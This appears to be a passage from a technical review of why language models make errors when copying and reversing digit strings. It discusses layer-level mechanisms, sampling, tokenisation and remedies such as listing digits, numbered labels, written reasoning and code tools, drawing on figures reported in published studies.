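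The push can also depend on the layout of the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B had a *format habit* of this kind. It answered 14 when given a list of repeated words separated by spaces, but not when the same list was separated by commas. If a similar habit caused the errors in long numbers, changing the separator should remove them. But an improvement wouldn't prove that a habit was the cause, because changing the separator also changes the tokens and the context that the model matches.

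In the third mechanism, *competition between candidates*, the right answer's lead is small because the prompt also supports another answer. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) described this in models that answered factual questions incorrectly. The right and wrong answers both built up over the earlier layers, and then certain layers selected the wrong one. The paper's explanation, that two circuits compete, was a hypothesis.

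A wrong number in the prompt can also displace the right answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) took arithmetic problems with a worked solution that ended in the right answer, and inserted a wrong number after it. Two small models gave the wrong number as their answer in 77% and 85% of cases when the inserted text read "actually it should be X", and in 45% and 26% when the number stood alone. One of the models, from the Llama family, gave the right answer in 74.5% of cases where the wrong number had already appeared in the text. The paper treats this as evidence of a weak filter against repetition.

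Filters of this kind can be useful. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied prompts in which one of two names occurs twice and the other name is the correct continuation. Early in training, the Pythia models (small open models for research) preferred the repeated name, and part of what they had to learn was to lower its score. Dahiya and Blondin found a set of attention heads that promoted the repeated name, and replacing the output of these heads with an average made the correct name more likely. Putting fully trained versions of the heads into the early models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training would produce.

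When a model copies a number such as 4775, a head that lowers the score of tokens already in the text would lower the score of the second 7, even though the right copy contains the 7 twice. This is speculation, and the outputs alone couldn't confirm it, because context matching also causes errors at repeated digits.

### Cases in which late layers were not to blame

When a digit leads in one layer and disappears in the next, the model may be operating normally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in several open-weight models. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. Layers therefore routinely reverse part of what the previous layer added, perhaps to make room for new information. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of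 the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

Suspicions about late layers can also prove wrong when researchers test individual components. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports signs that something in the late layers was suppressing right answers about short-term and long-term choices. The researchers suspected the MLP blocks in layers 28 to 35, but when they patched those blocks one by one, none had an effect large enough to explain the pattern. Datta and colleagues did not patch the components they suspected of causing the wrong answers, so their suspicion could also be wrong.

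Some wrong answers form early. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 clips that a model understood from the sound but misinterpreted when given only its own written caption. In most cases the wrong interpretation became dominant at about the depth where right answers normally first appear, and no later layer revised it. But the captions had left out the decisive detail, so there was no right answer for a late layer to replace.

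In other cases the right value never seems to form. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) looked for hidden intermediate results while models processed filler tokens. When a task required adding two facts, their sum appeared among the top-ranked numbers 10 to 16 times as often when the model's final answer was right as when it was wrong. If late layers were the main source of error, the sum should have appeared about equally often in both cases. The lens can miss a value that is present in another form, so this doesn't prove that the sum was absent. But a claim of overwriting needs this comparison, and the result here is evidence against overwriting.

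### What carries over to copying and reversing digits

The effect that Venkatesh attributes to layer 14 may not extend to digits. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 when the list contained ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X". It correctly answered 10 for ten 1s or ten 0s, and it answered 9 for ten 7s. Venkatesh concludes that the model tends to answer 8 for words and letters but not for digits. The test covered one model and one list length, so the two correct answers could also come from a preference for the round number 10. Still, the effect did not appear with digit tokens, and the task was counting rather than copying or reversing.

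Counting and copying also fail at different lengths. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had two models copy long lists of repeated items into a tool call, without asking them to count the items.

| Model | Longest list counted reliably | Longest list copied exactly | Typical failure in copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 352 items | 420 items | 50 to 200 items too few |
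| Second | 89 items | 448 items | Up to 475 items too many |

The second model copied lists five times as long as those it could count. Whatever causes its counting errors at 90 items, which may include a late layer overwriting the count, doesn't cause copying errors at that length. The two tasks may still share some mechanisms, since the models' copying failures resembled their counting failures.

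The experiment closest to copying uses words. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) assigned values to two names in a prompt, such as "apple" to KEY1 and, later, "banana" to KEY2. After a long stretch of filler with many decoys, the model had to repeat the value of KEY1. Each value was one of about 50 single-token words, so the model only had to find the right word and write it.

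With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5 3B answered correctly in 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of its errors, or about 410 trials, it chose another of the candidate words. On those trials, a linear probe on the final vector identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Doubling the filler to 512 tokens reduced the probe's accuracy to 39%, and the model got no answers right.

Karim and colleagues describe the right word as present but not used. That doesn't mean a late layer overwrote it. At layer 18, halfway through the model, the probe at the answer position was right only 8% of the time, so the right word became readable there late. If it had formed early and been lost later, the probe should have done better at the halfway point. The right word seems to appear in the last half of the layers, but too weakly to become the model's answer.

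The patching results from Karim and colleagues are consistent with competition between layers. In three model families, late attention layers helped restore the right word, while late MLP blocks worked against it. They also found that restating the assigned values every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler. The late MLP blocks evidently don't always block the right word, and the model can still output it if attention can retrieve a nearby copy. When a model copies a number, the source is usually close and contains no deliberate decoys, but the number's other digits could compete with the right one in a similar way.

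No published study appears to have tested directly whether later layers replace correct digits when a model copies or reverses a number. Wen and colleagues and *Copying Under Repetition* both studied how models find the next token, but neither checked whether a correct token ranked first in one layer and then lost that rank in a later one.

Such a test would start from copies and reversals that an open-weight model gets wrong, and look only at the first wrong digit, because that digit can influence the ones after it. The lens would show whether the right digit had led at an earlier layer. This alone would prove little, because some digit is always ahead of the other nine. If the leading digit changed at random and there were six different stretches of layers with their own leader, the right digit would lead at least one of them with a probability of

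$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%.$$

Researchers would therefore have to check whether the right digit leads more often than the other digits in the source. Then they would remove the part of the model that seems to put the wrong digit ahead and, with the usual controls for ablation, check whether the wrong copies become right. Models with three-digit tokens might give clearer results. There are 1,000 such tokens, so a particular one, such as 139, would seldom lead by chance unless the model confused it with another token from the source.

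## Writing digits one token at a time, and what spelling out, reasoning and code change

Even if the right digit has the highest logit after the last layer, the model can still write a different one, because a separate step turns the logits $z_i$ into a token. Most programs first divide them by a *temperature* $T$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program writes a "7" that trails "1" by 2 logits about one time in eight, as in the earlier example. At 0.6 this falls to 3.4%, and near zero the program always picks the leading token. Many programs also use *nucleus sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set share, such as 95%. With that cutoff, the program never writes "7" at a temperature of 0.6, because "1" alone has 96.6%. At a temperature of 1, "1" has only 88%, so the program can still write "7".

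Random sampling matters only when the model is unsure of the next digit. If the correct digit's logit is 10 higher than the wrong digit's, sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce the wrong digit about once in 22,000 draws. Lowering the temperature therefore prevents some errors, but none of those where the wrong digit has the highest logit.

The chosen token then joins the text, and the model looks up the same vector for it as for any other 7, so that vector doesn't record that the 7 was an unlikely draw. The vectors at earlier positions may still hold traces of the 1, and later positions can attend to them. A model that reasons in writing can't delete the 7, but it can add a correction. If the user wants only the number, the correction would spoil the answer.

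### What follows a wrong digit

Suppose a model copying 58213964 writes 582 and then a wrong digit instead of the 1. The digits it writes next depend on how it finds its place in the original number. The finished copies below assume that the model makes no other errors and that context matching uses only the last digit.

| Written instead of the 1 | Copy by context matching | Copy by position |
|---|---|---|
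| 3 | 5823964 | 58233964 |
| 9 | 582964 | 58293964 |
| 7 | No match for the 7 | 58273964 |

A model that matches contexts matches the 3 it has just written to the 3 in the source and continues with 964. Its copy omits one digit, and nothing in the last few tokens indicates that anything is missing. Given the same wrong token, a model that works by position has written four digits, so it fetches the fifth, which is another 3. Its copy has the right length but one digit is substituted.

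The 9 causes a larger error under context matching because it occurs further along in the source. The model continues from there and omits both the 1 and the 3. The 7 doesn't occur in the source, so a model that matches single digits finds no match. A model that matches several digits and tolerates a mismatch can still continue correctly with the 3, because 5827 resembles 5821 more than any other part of the source.

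A model that copies by position can still omit a digit. If its count of written digits becomes one too high and stays that way, it also writes 5823964. But a single slip of attention leaves the other digits in their correct positions.

Reversal works similarly. Suppose a model reversing 58213964 has written 4693 and should continue with 1285. If it writes 8 instead of 1 and then looks for the digit before 8 in the source, it writes 5, reaches the start of the number and stops at 469385. If it tracked its position instead, it would write 285 after the wrong digit and finish with 46938285.

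So an omission can begin as an emission error, such as an unlucky sampling draw, even if attention had found the right digit. Counting omissions and substitutions in finished outputs therefore doesn't show how often each cause occurs. Longer tokens probably make it less likely that a wrong token sends the model to another place in the source. In a random 100-digit number, a wrong single digit appears about ten times elsewhere in the source, so the model has many places to jump to. A random wrong three-digit token has only about a 3% chance of matching one of the source's 33 three-digit tokens.

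### The pull of familiar strings

A language model learns to produce likely text, and this can affect its output even when a task has only one right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this by having GPT-4 reverse lists of words. GPT-4 got 97% right when the correct output was a likely sentence, but only 53% when it was an unlikely one. A model can partly guess a likely sentence from its words without tracking their order, so the 53% score is probably the better guide to performance on strings of random digits.

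*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recalls a similar result for a simple cipher, which GPT-4 decoded correctly in 51% of cases when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It also points to a Bayesian explanation. For two candidate digits $a$ and $b$, this can be written roughly as

$$\frac{P(a \mid \text{source, text so far})}{P(b \mid \text{source, text so far})} = \frac{P(\text{source} \mid a, \text{text so far})}{P(\text{source} \mid b, \text{text so far})} \times \frac{P(a \mid \text{text so far})}{P(b \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

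The first factor on the right is the evidence from the source, and the second is how much ordinary text favours one digit over the other. Suppose a model is copying 12345687 and has written 123456. The next digit should be 8, but 7 is far more common there in ordinary text. If it is 1,000 times as common, the evidence from the source has to favour 8 by more than 1,000 to 1. A model that read the source perfectly would still write 8, because its evidence would easily outweigh that ratio. In a random number the second factor is close to 1, so it has little effect.

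Reasoning weakens this pull toward likely answers but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was in all four tasks, including reversing word lists. In the cipher task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write more reasoning before unlikely answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likelihood may still matter because each written step favours likely text, and because the model tends to choose lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers.

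They also found that rare versions of a task can be harder than common ones. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order was harder for o1-preview than sorting them alphabetically, but only when all the words began with the same letter. Reversing a number is much rarer in ordinary text than repeating it, so a similar effect could be part of why reversing is harder.

In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit single letters in common English words. When asked to delete the "n" from "include", a model wrote "include" instead of "iclude", and when asked to turn "chat" into "chac", it wrote "chat". Xiong and colleagues call this auto-correction, but they give examples and don't count how often it happens.

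The closest result for numbers comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026). Dalton had three versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open-weight model, from different stages of post-training add numbers of two, four and six digits. When they had to write the sum from right to left, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% in the final version and from 81.6% to 22.7% in the earliest. In principle this order should make addition easier, because carries also move from right to left. Its unfamiliarity seems to have outweighed that advantage, though the two tests used different sums and the task combines addition with reversal.

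None of these experiments measures how much familiar digit sequences affect copying. A direct test would have models copy well-known numbers, such as the digits of π, with one digit changed, and compare the errors with those on random numbers. If familiarity causes errors, the models should often write the original digit instead of the changed one.

### Losing an answer inside the model or on the page

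A model can have the right value and still give the wrong answer in two ways. First, the value can be in the residual stream but not reach the output within a single pass through the layers. This failure is visible only in the model's vectors. Second, the model can write out its working and then give a wrong final answer, even though the working contains the right value or the model could have answered correctly without writing it out. Anyone can look for this failure in the text.

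Dalton's results show how hard it is to establish the first gap. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the carry into a column with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then tried to reverse the carry in 64 pairs of problems, which should change exactly one digit of the answer. Swapping a learned part of the vector produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in the earliest version and 12.5% in the final one. Replacing the whole vectors of eight tokens never produced it. These experiments don't show where or how the model uses the carry, even though probes can detect it.

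Xiong and colleagues illustrate the second gap with an example from Llama 3.1 8B. Asked whether "hello" contains an "a", the model began its reply with "Yes". It then checked the five letters and correctly found that none was an "a", but still concluded that "a" was the fifth letter. The conclusion may just repeat the answer it had already given.

Dalton tested more systematically how written working affects answers. The earliest and final versions of Olmo each worked through the same 100 additions step by step, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers. Dalton then put each version's reasoning in the other's context as if the other had written it, and also gave each version its own reasoning back. The table shows the share of correct answers.

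| Reasoning supplied | Earliest version answers | Final version answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| First two thirds of the earliest version's | 19% | 20% |
| All of the earliest version's | 89% | 91% |
| First two thirds of the final version's | 22% | 17% |
| All of the final version's | 96% | 95% |

On ten of the problems, both versions answered correctly without reasoning, but the earliest version's reasoning had led to a wrong answer. When given all of that reasoning up to the final answer, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten. The final version repeated it on seven and answered the other three correctly.

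The two versions are stages of one model, so they aren't independent. The earliest version was also continuing its own text, so it was likely to repeat its errors. The seven cases from the final version are stronger evidence, since it was reading reasoning it hadn't written and could have solved the problem directly from the prompt. The difference between ten and seven is too small to show that later training makes a model less likely to repeat written errors. If both versions were equally likely to repeat them, the three cases where they differed would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Dalton also found no reliable difference between the versions over all 100 problems.

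In these ten cases, the error was most likely already in the working before the final step, and the models followed the working instead of solving the problem again. The low scores after two thirds of the reasoning have a similar explanation. The whole problem was still in the prompt, but partial sums and unfinished steps came between it and the answer. When a model copies or reverses a number in several written steps, a wrong digit in an early step could carry through to the answer in the same way, though Dalton tested only addition.

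### Listing the digits

If errors disappear when a remedy removes one possible cause, that cause probably contributed to them. Here is how four remedies apply to reversing 58213964.

| Remedy | What the model reads or writes | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | 5, 8, 2, 1, 3, 9, 6, 4 | Several digits in one token |
| Numbering | 1:5, 2:8, 3:2, 4:1, 5:3, 6:9, 7:6, 8:4 | Losing the position |
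| Written steps | 5, then 85, then 285, and so on | Too much work in one run through the layers |
| Code | "58213964"[::-1] | Errors in writing the reversed digits |

In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reversed strings given either as plain text or as a list of separate characters. One prompt asked the model to think step by step. Another prescribed the steps: take the first character off the source, put it in front of the result, write out what remains of the source, and repeat. These are the shares of random strings that the model reversed perfectly, with 1,000 strings in each length range.

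| Characters | Plain, free steps | Listed, free steps | Plain, prescribed steps | Listed, prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 46.0% | 70.0% | 50.2% | 72.1% |
| 10–15 | 8.6% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 56.9% |
| 15–20 | 2.5% | 20.1% | 24.9% | 44.4% |
| 20–25 | 0.3% | 9.6% | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| 25–30 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |

Listing the characters helped at every length, so grouping characters into tokens clearly caused some of the errors. Others must have had a different cause, because the model still failed on about three quarters of the longest strings even with listed characters and prescribed steps.

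Listing might help less with numbers, which this test did not include, because tokenisers usually cut digits by a fixed rule but split random letters irregularly. Zhang and colleagues write that digits did well in reversal, but they report reversal results only for random strings and words. They did use digits for sorting, where listing raised accuracy from 56.2% to 84.4% for 5 to 10 digits and from 7.9% to 33.0% for 10 to 15.

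With listed characters and free steps, the model reversed 70.0% of random strings of 5 to 10 characters but only 56.5% of dictionary words. The familiar spelling of a word might interfere with writing it backwards. But the words and random strings may have differed in length within that range, and the gap was much smaller with plain text.

Separating digits can also reduce accuracy. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of the numbers to be added, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.3% in the final version of Olmo and from 81.6% to 62.5% in the earliest. Again, the two samples contained different sums. Commas between groups of three digits had helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with addition, but commas are a familiar format and kept the groups whole, while a bar after every digit is unusual and changes every token.

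Listing the digits also lengthens the text: in a model with three-digit tokens, an eight-digit number takes three tokens, but a list of its digits with commas takes at least 15. Attention then has to cover longer distances, so listing may ease the tokenisation problem while making positions harder to track.

### Numbering the digits

Numbering the digits lets the model find each one by matching its label instead of tracking its position. In a source written as 1:5, 2:8, 3:2 and so on, every label is unique, even if the number contains long runs of the same digit. To copy the number, the model writes the next label, finds it in the source and copies the digit after it. To reverse the number, it starts with the last label and counts down, writing 8:4, 7:6, 6:9. It doesn't have to look for the digit before a given digit, which pretrained models do poorly, or work out how far back the source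 digit is, which changes at each step.

Labelling digits with their positions is promising, but there is little direct evidence that it works. *Copying Under Repetition* mentions recent work by Kraus and colleagues that adds signpost tokens to written reasoning to overcome limits on copying and retrieval. Labels mark position in the text, much as 2D-RoPE and prime-period encodings do inside the model. If many errors occur because the model loses its place, labels should help most with reversal and with repetitive numbers such as 7000000007, and less when the model finds the right digit but writes another.

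The labels have to be right, and the model may not be good at producing them. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet count letters in strings of 30 to 40 letters. When the letters were in quotation marks and separated by commas, the model's working listed the index of each match, and it counted the "a"s correctly 87.3% of the time. Accuracy was 91.4% when the letters were separated by commas without quotation marks, where the sample working had no index. They suspect that the extra index text interfered with the counting. This is weak evidence against labels, because the two formats also differ in the quotation marks and counting doesn't require finding a digit by its label. For copying and reversal, an ordinary program could add the labels before the model reads the number, which would avoid numbering mistakes.

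Labelling each digit at least triples the number of tokens if the label, the colon and the digit each take one. The labels also have to be removed from the answer. If the model removes them, it has to copy the digits once more, without labels.

### Spelling out before editing

Xiong and colleagues separated reading a word's characters from editing them by having a model spell out the word letter by letter, edit the list, and then put the word back together. They tested this method on the 1,000 most common English words and compared it with other prompts. These are the results for GPT-3.5.

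| Edit | One worked example | Free reasoning | Spelling out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a letter | 87.5% | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Inserting a letter | 15.9% | 5.0% | 89.8% |
| Replacing a letter | 66.3% | 50.6% | 93.7% |

The gain depends on writing out the characters that the task needs, not merely on writing more text, since free reasoning did worse than a single worked example in all three tasks. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also improved on every task, although the last two still made many errors.

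Rebuilding the word was the hardest step. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy was 99.3% for spelling out, 89.6% for editing and 63.6% for rebuilding. The later figures may include mistakes carried over from earlier steps. Either way, spelling out was nearly perfect, so reading the characters was not the main difficulty once the model had written them down. The auto-correction errors are consistent with this, because a familiar word can replace the right letters when the model returns to ordinary spelling.

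A reversed number needs a similar final step. A model that has correctly written 4, 6, 9, 3, 1, 2, 8, 5 still has to join the digits into 46931285, which with three-digit tokens means forming 469, 312 and 85. This should be easier than rebuilding a word, because a random number has no familiar spelling that the model might write by mistake, but it can still introduce an error. The user can avoid this step by having a program join the digits.

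### Written reasoning

Zhang and colleagues argue that written reasoning is necessary for reversal. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but they say that tasks such as counting and string reversal take more sequential steps as the input gets longer. The model feeds each written step back in at the first layer, so writing gives it as many rounds of computation as it needs.

This argument fits tasks in which each result depends on the previous one, but not reversal, where each digit of the answer is a copy of one source digit and doesn't depend on the value of any other. The small models in *Position Coupling* reversed strings of up to 300 symbols with a single layer once they had the right position numbers. *Copying Under Repetition* also notes that a circuit of fixed depth can produce the next token of a copy, however long the string is. Too much work in one run through the layers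 is therefore a poor explanation for errors in reversal.

Written steps can still help by replacing an unfamiliar operation with familiar ones. In the prescribed procedure, the model takes the first character, then copies the rest forwards, so it never has to start at the end of the source. For strings of 25 to 30 characters in plain text, prescribed steps raised accuracy from 0.4% to 12.6%, even though both prompts allowed written reasoning. The test didn't include answers given without reasoning, so it doesn't show how much reasoning helps overall.

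Writing out every step requires a lot of copying. Suppose a model reverses a string of 30 characters and writes both the remaining source and the growing result at each step. Together these always contain 30 characters, so the model writes 900 characters over 30 steps. If every character has to be right, an accuracy of 99.84% per character gives a success rate of about 24%, close to the 23.8% that GPT-4o mini reached on listed strings of 25 to 30 characters. The agreement may be a coincidence, but a low rate of copying errors would be enough to explain the result. Listing the digits once and reading them off from the end would take far fewer characters but would bring back the unfamiliar backward step.

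Reasoning can also lower accuracy or fail to end. In Dalton's 100 easy additions, both versions of Olmo did best without it. On a larger set with up to six digits, reasoning raised the final version's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The earliest version's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.1%, but that gain could have been due to chance. These figures cover only problems the model finished both with and without reasoning. The final version did so on 63 of the 128 six-digit problems, so the comparison leaves out one of the main drawbacks of reasoning, which is that it sometimes doesn't end.

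Dalton also blocked the model's attention to parts of its own working. Hiding the step that used a carry changed the relevant digit of the answer about as often as hiding a random step. When Dalton also hid the previous step, which had established the carry, the final version changed the digit more often than when Dalton hid two random steps. The model could apparently recover a missing value from neighbouring text, so some repetition in the working may protect against errors, even though it gives the model more digits to write.

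### Code and copy tools

Code takes the reversal itself out of the model's hands. The model writes "58213964"[::-1] in Python, and the program returns the characters in reverse order without error. The model still has to copy the number into the code and, unless the program displays the result directly, copy the result into its answer. If each copy is right with probability $c$ and the two are independent, the whole procedure succeeds with probability

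$$c^2.$$

The digit-span results of de Langis and colleagues allow a rough comparison for 50 digits. With $c = 0.99$, the lowest copying score they found, reversal by code would succeed about 98% of the time. Based on its direct reversal score, Llama 3.1 70B, their best model, would succeed without code only about 54% of the time at that length, if errors are independent and equally likely at every digit. So code should help a lot with reversing ordinary numbers, but it can't help a model copy a number, since the model would still have to copy the number into the code.

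Models still make copying errors when they use code. When Wen and colleagues had frontier models copy measurements into Python lists, the models often failed, though those lists were highly repetitive. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro also miscopied some of its program's answers. A program that receives a wrong digit computes the wrong result without warning.

The code can also lose digits if it treats the number as a number instead of as text. It then drops leading zeros, so the reversal of 120 becomes 21 instead of 021. Python's ordinary decimal type, the float, also keeps only about 17 significant digits, too few for the 28-digit decimals that Haque and colleagues used. The quotation marks around 58213964 make it text, which prevents both problems.

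McCoy and colleagues suggest that components that run Python code might correct models' bias toward familiar strings, because such components don't rely on probabilities, but they didn't test this. If the model copies 12345687 into its code as 12345678, the program will reverse the wrong number.

A copy tool can avoid this by never having the model write the digits. The model would produce an instruction such as "reverse the first number in the user's message", and the tool would take the number from the original text and insert the result directly into the answer. The model could still point to the wrong number or choose the wrong operation, but it couldn't change individual digits. Comparing this tool with ordinary code on the same numbers would show how many errors come from copying digits into and out of the program. The tool needs access to the original message and the final answer,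 which a program that only runs the model's code often lacks. With that access, it can also check a copy or reversal the model wrote itself by comparing the two strings, which takes very little computation.
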